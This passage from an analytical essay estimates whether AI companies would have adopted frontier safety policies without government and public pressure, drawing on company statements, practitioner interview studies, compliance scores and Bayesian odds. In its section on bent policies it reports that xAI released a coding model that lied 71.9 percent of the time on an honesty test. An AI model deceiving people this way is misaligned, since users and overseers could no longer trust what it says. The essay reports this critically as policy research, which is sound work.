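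OpenAI has linked its policy to outside commitments without saying that they caused it. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, summarizes the October 2023 update as a progress report on the company's promises to the White House. In its announcement that month, OpenAI said the planned policy would "complement and extend" its existing work on risk. At Seoul in May 2024, it described the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) lists the Preparedness Framework under OpenAI's progress on the commitments from Britain and Seoul. This evidence is consistent with OpenAI writing the policy because governments were asking, but also with it writing the policy anyway.

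Meta came closest to naming an outside cause. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), it presented its framework as "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul, but it did not say that it would have had no framework without that commitment.

Supporters outside government have said surprisingly little about what caused companies to adopt these policies. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies "could very much live or die right now based on public support". Hubinger was trying to win over people who wanted a complete pause in AI development, so he had a reason to tell them that their support mattered. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher wrote about research by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. She claimed no credit for the policies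 and concentrated on how companies had evaded or weakened them.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Claim | What the speaker gains | Against interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Public | METR's framework "inspired" the policy | An independent expert's good name | Slightly, since it gives away credit |
| Anthropic, October 2023 | British government | Agreement with the government's idea, or a wish to see rivals follow, "motivated" publication | Goodwill before a summit | No |
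| UK Government, October 2023 | Press and public | Companies published after a minister's request | Credit before a summit | No |
| UK Government, same release | Press and public | Several companies were already practising capability scaling | Little | Yes |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Summit delegates and public | The Seoul commitments match steps it had already taken | A reputation for acting unprompted | No |
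| Meta, February 2025 | Public | Its framework is in line with its Seoul commitment | A reputation for keeping promises | No |
| METR, March 2025 | Policymakers and researchers | METR introduced the concept, and companies began publishing voluntarily | Credit for the idea | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public and critics | Its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Credit while it loosens the policy | No |

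Nearly everyone in the table takes some credit, so we can infer little from their claims about what would have happened otherwise. Meta's apparent admission that it acted under pressure may be unreliable, because a company that prefers voluntary promises to laws has good reason to show that such promises work. The British concession deserves the most weight, but it suggests only that some companies did not need the government's October guidance. They might still have needed the White House commitments or the expectation of a law.

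Sworn evidence about why companies adopted their safety policies would be more valuable than press releases. Two heads of AI companies testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but their reported testimony does not address that question. Musk, who founded xAI, said against his own interest that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI suffers from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity".

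### What AI staff have told interviewers

Researchers have interviewed AI staff about outside pressure for years, but rarely about frontier safety policies. For a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Many said their employers dealt with the harms of their AI systems only when the press, customers or regulators pushed them to. For a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk.

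*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. In the early studies, developers who tested their systems for unfairness often did so after a public incident or because one colleague kept insisting. One group reported being told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for biases. Studies from 2023 onwards more often found regular procedures and specialized staff.

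Practitioners named different sources of their awareness depending on where they worked. Europeans often mentioned EU law, especially on data protection. Many Americans and Britons said they first took the subject seriously when their company introduced a policy on it or when the public began debating it. Those policies may themselves have been responses to outside pressure.

The most recent findings are also mixed. In a 2025 study, Emmanuelle Vaast returned to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, who saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. In another 2025 study, by Habiba and colleagues, German practitioners attributed their employers' rules on explaining how models reach their outputs to a combination of regulation, client demands, risk management and internal ethics policies. Deng and colleagues, five of whose nine authors work at Microsoft, concluded that policymakers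 could use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build up their capacity early, which fits the idea that companies act on pressure they only expect.

Practitioners in these studies said what had prompted or hindered a practice, but none of the studies asked whether their company would have adopted it by a certain date without that prompting. Most of the research concerns fairness, explanations and record-keeping rather than the catastrophic risks that frontier safety policies cover. The studies make outside pressure a plausible cause, but they can't show how often it was decisive.

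### What companies did when the pressure changed

If a company would have adopted a safeguard without outside pressure, it should keep the safeguard when that pressure falls. Researchers can therefore check what insiders say against the company's later conduct, as long as the pressure really fell and little else changed.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

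These scores show that a public promise to a government did not guarantee visible action, but they don't measure what the promise changed. OpenAI might have scored 83 percent without signing anything. The researchers counted only what companies had published, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. They also stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the administration that had obtained the commitments left office, so the scores describe only how companies acted under that pressure. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done about each commitment, partly to clarify whether the companies had changed their behaviour "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments".

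Federal pressure fell in January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's requirements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as reducing the outside constraint on AI companies. Yet Meta, Amazon and others published their frontier safety policies weeks later. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy during 2025.

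The companies had already promised at Seoul to publish these policies by a deadline, and breaking the promise at the next summit would have been embarrassing, so the policies may still have depended on pressure. Some companies put little effort into keeping the promise. xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and the fuller version arrived six months late. By March 2025, twenty companies had made the promise, and some of them had still published nothing.

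Pressure rose elsewhere as it fell in Washington. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which obliges them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. So since January 2026, the fact that a large American developer has a policy is almost no evidence of whether it would have one voluntarily.

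What a company does beyond the legal minimum is still informative. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher criticized it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and saw having two documents as a way to keep the detailed commitments from becoming legally binding. The criticism may be fair, but Anthropic also kept a policy the law did not require. OpenAI made a similar division in 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework "focused on specific regulatory obligations" that applies parts of its broader approach to safety.

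Anthropic then loosened the voluntary policy. The version of 24 February 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds public risk reports and safety goals, but it no longer commits the company to pause development if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

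The second reason could be read as an admission that the pause commitment had depended on outside pressure, but it is not against Anthropic's interest, because blaming the political climate makes the retreat look less like a choice. Competition explains the change at least as well. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this as the company's main justification, along with a perverse incentive in the old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a costly pause.

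Competition could have weakened a commitment that Anthropic first made without outside pressure, so the retreat is only weak evidence that pressure produced the original policy. It is better evidence of how long such commitments last. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) treats the revision as a breach of trust and points out that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky can explain the revision as an insider, but he could describe Anthropic's 2023 decision only as an outsider who had helped METR with its proposal.

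Other companies have also bent their policies. xAI stated in its policy that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI classified a model released in February 2026 as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards that critics thought its policy required. The company replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous. Gallagher was arguing for stricter laws and so had a reason to choose failures, but the cases are specific enough for readers to check.

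Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let all of them relax their standards together. A policy that promises little is easy to publish, so even a company with little interest in safety might have produced one eventually to reassure customers or recruits.

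Autumn 2026 offers another test, because outside pressure has returned while competition shows no sign of easing. If companies loosened their policies mainly because pressure fell, some should now tighten them again. If they loosened them mainly because of competition, they should mostly leave the policies as they are and ask for laws that bind everyone. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which fits the second prediction. Anthropic's six-week training delay fits the first somewhat better, though it was a single delay rather than a standing commitment.

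### Estimates for the first adopter and the rest

A reasonable starting estimate is an even chance that Anthropic would have adopted a frontier safety policy without outside pressure. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and built the company's reputation on it, so such a policy suited the company. But in the two years before governments took a strong interest in AI, neither Anthropic nor any other company published one.

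Two pieces of evidence then raise the estimate. The idea came from a nonprofit rather than a government, which seems more likely if Anthropic would have acted without government pressure (probability 0.8) than if it would not have (0.5, since a company responding to pressure would also want a ready-made template). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6. Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence, because the company kept a voluntary policy beyond what the law required but dropped the commitment to pause. A ratio of about 1.2 seems right for this conduct as a whole. Multiplying even starting odds by 1.6 and 1.2 gives odds of 1.92, or a 66 percent chance that Anthropic would have published a policy by September 2024 without government pressure.

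The company's own statements get a ratio of 1, because it would probably have made them either way. The British concession also gets a ratio of 1, because it concerns only the government's guidance, not all outside pressure. If the starting probability varies from 35 to 65 percent, the first ratio from 1.2 to 2, and the second from 0.9 to 1.5, the result ranges from 37 to 85 percent.

Also removing METR's proposal lowers the estimate. Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that Anthropic's own staff would have come up with something similar in time, given that the company would have acted with the proposal. The overall chance is then 0.66 × 0.65, or 43 percent. Removing the expectation of future regulation would lower it further, but it is hard to tell from the public record how far.

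The other companies' chances depend partly on Anthropic's, because a world without outside pressure might also lack Anthropic's example. If *a* is the chance that Anthropic would have published, the chance for another company is

a × (its chance with Anthropic's example) + (1 − a) × (its chance without it).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had large safety teams and published before the Seoul deadline existed. If each had a 60 percent chance of publishing with Anthropic's example and a 30 percent chance without it, its overall chance is 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.3, or about 50 percent. For a typical company among the other nine, 20 and 5 percent seem more plausible, because none of them had published after eight months of Anthropic's example, even with governments pressing. Those figures give an overall chance of about 15 percent.

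| Company | Outside pressure removed | Chance of a policy anyway | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by September 2024 | Donelan's request only | Over 95% | 90–99% |
| Anthropic, by September 2024 | All government and public pressure | 66% | 37–85% |
| Anthropic, by September 2024 | The same, and METR's proposal | 43% | 18–68% |
| OpenAI or Google DeepMind, by March 2025 | All government and public pressure | 50% | 21–75% |
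| A typical company among the other nine, by March 2025 | All government and public pressure | 15% | 5–31% |

Someone who starts with a 20 percent estimate for Anthropic would end with 32 percent instead of 66. The gap between Anthropic and the later companies is more reliable, since the two ranges do not overlap. It also fits the content of the policies, because three of the nine later ones lack capability thresholds, which all of the first three have.

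The estimates are for publishing any policy that meets the minimum definition. Every figure should be lower for a policy that commits the company to stop training a model when its safeguards are inadequate.

### What would narrow the ranges

For Anthropic, the most useful document would be the earliest dated draft of its safety policy. On 4 May 2023 the White House called in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company and Microsoft to discuss AI's risks. Suppose the probability that a draft exists from before that meeting is 0.3 if Anthropic would have acted without outside pressure, and 0.1 if it would not have. Finding one would raise the estimate that Anthropic would have acted anyway from 66 to 85 percent. A complete file with no such draft would lower it only to 60 percent, because companies often discuss an idea for months before writing it down.

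Other records would help with particular links in the story:

- Donelan's letter, its exact date, and her officials' earlier correspondence with METR would show whether the request and Anthropic's policy had a common source.
- METR's emails with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show who approached whom, and how far each company's plans had got before the July 2023 commitments.
- OpenAI's plans and budget for its Preparedness team would show whether the British summit changed the date, the content or neither.
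- Messages inside Meta, Amazon and Microsoft from before May 2024 would show whether anyone was already writing a framework when the company signed up at Seoul.
- Working drafts of Anthropic's February 2026 revision would show when the pause commitment disappeared and what reasons staff gave at the time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a dated list of earlier versions. A researcher can compare the published texts now, but she needs the drafts written between them to separate the effects of competition from those of politics.

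The interviews should start with the people who shaped METR's proposal. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with helping to frame it. These three could say which companies were already interested and which needed persuading. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so a study should not treat Karnofsky and Anthropic's leaders as independent witnesses.

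The researcher should look for an Anthropic executive who could have blocked the 2023 policy and for someone who left the company before July of that year. Donelan and the officials who drafted the request could say whether they knew that Anthropic's policy was coming. For the later companies, the best witness may be whoever had to produce a framework before the Paris summit. That person would know whether the work began from an existing internal plan or was prompted by the deadline.

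Confidentiality agreements may keep current staff from speaking openly, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may also censor themselves with outside reviewers when everyone at the company gains from a model's release or a higher share price. Reviewers who interview staff privately to check whether a company follows its policy could, with little extra effort, also ask whether it would have adopted a given safeguard without outside pressure. They could ask the same question about the policy's next revision before the company has decided what to change.
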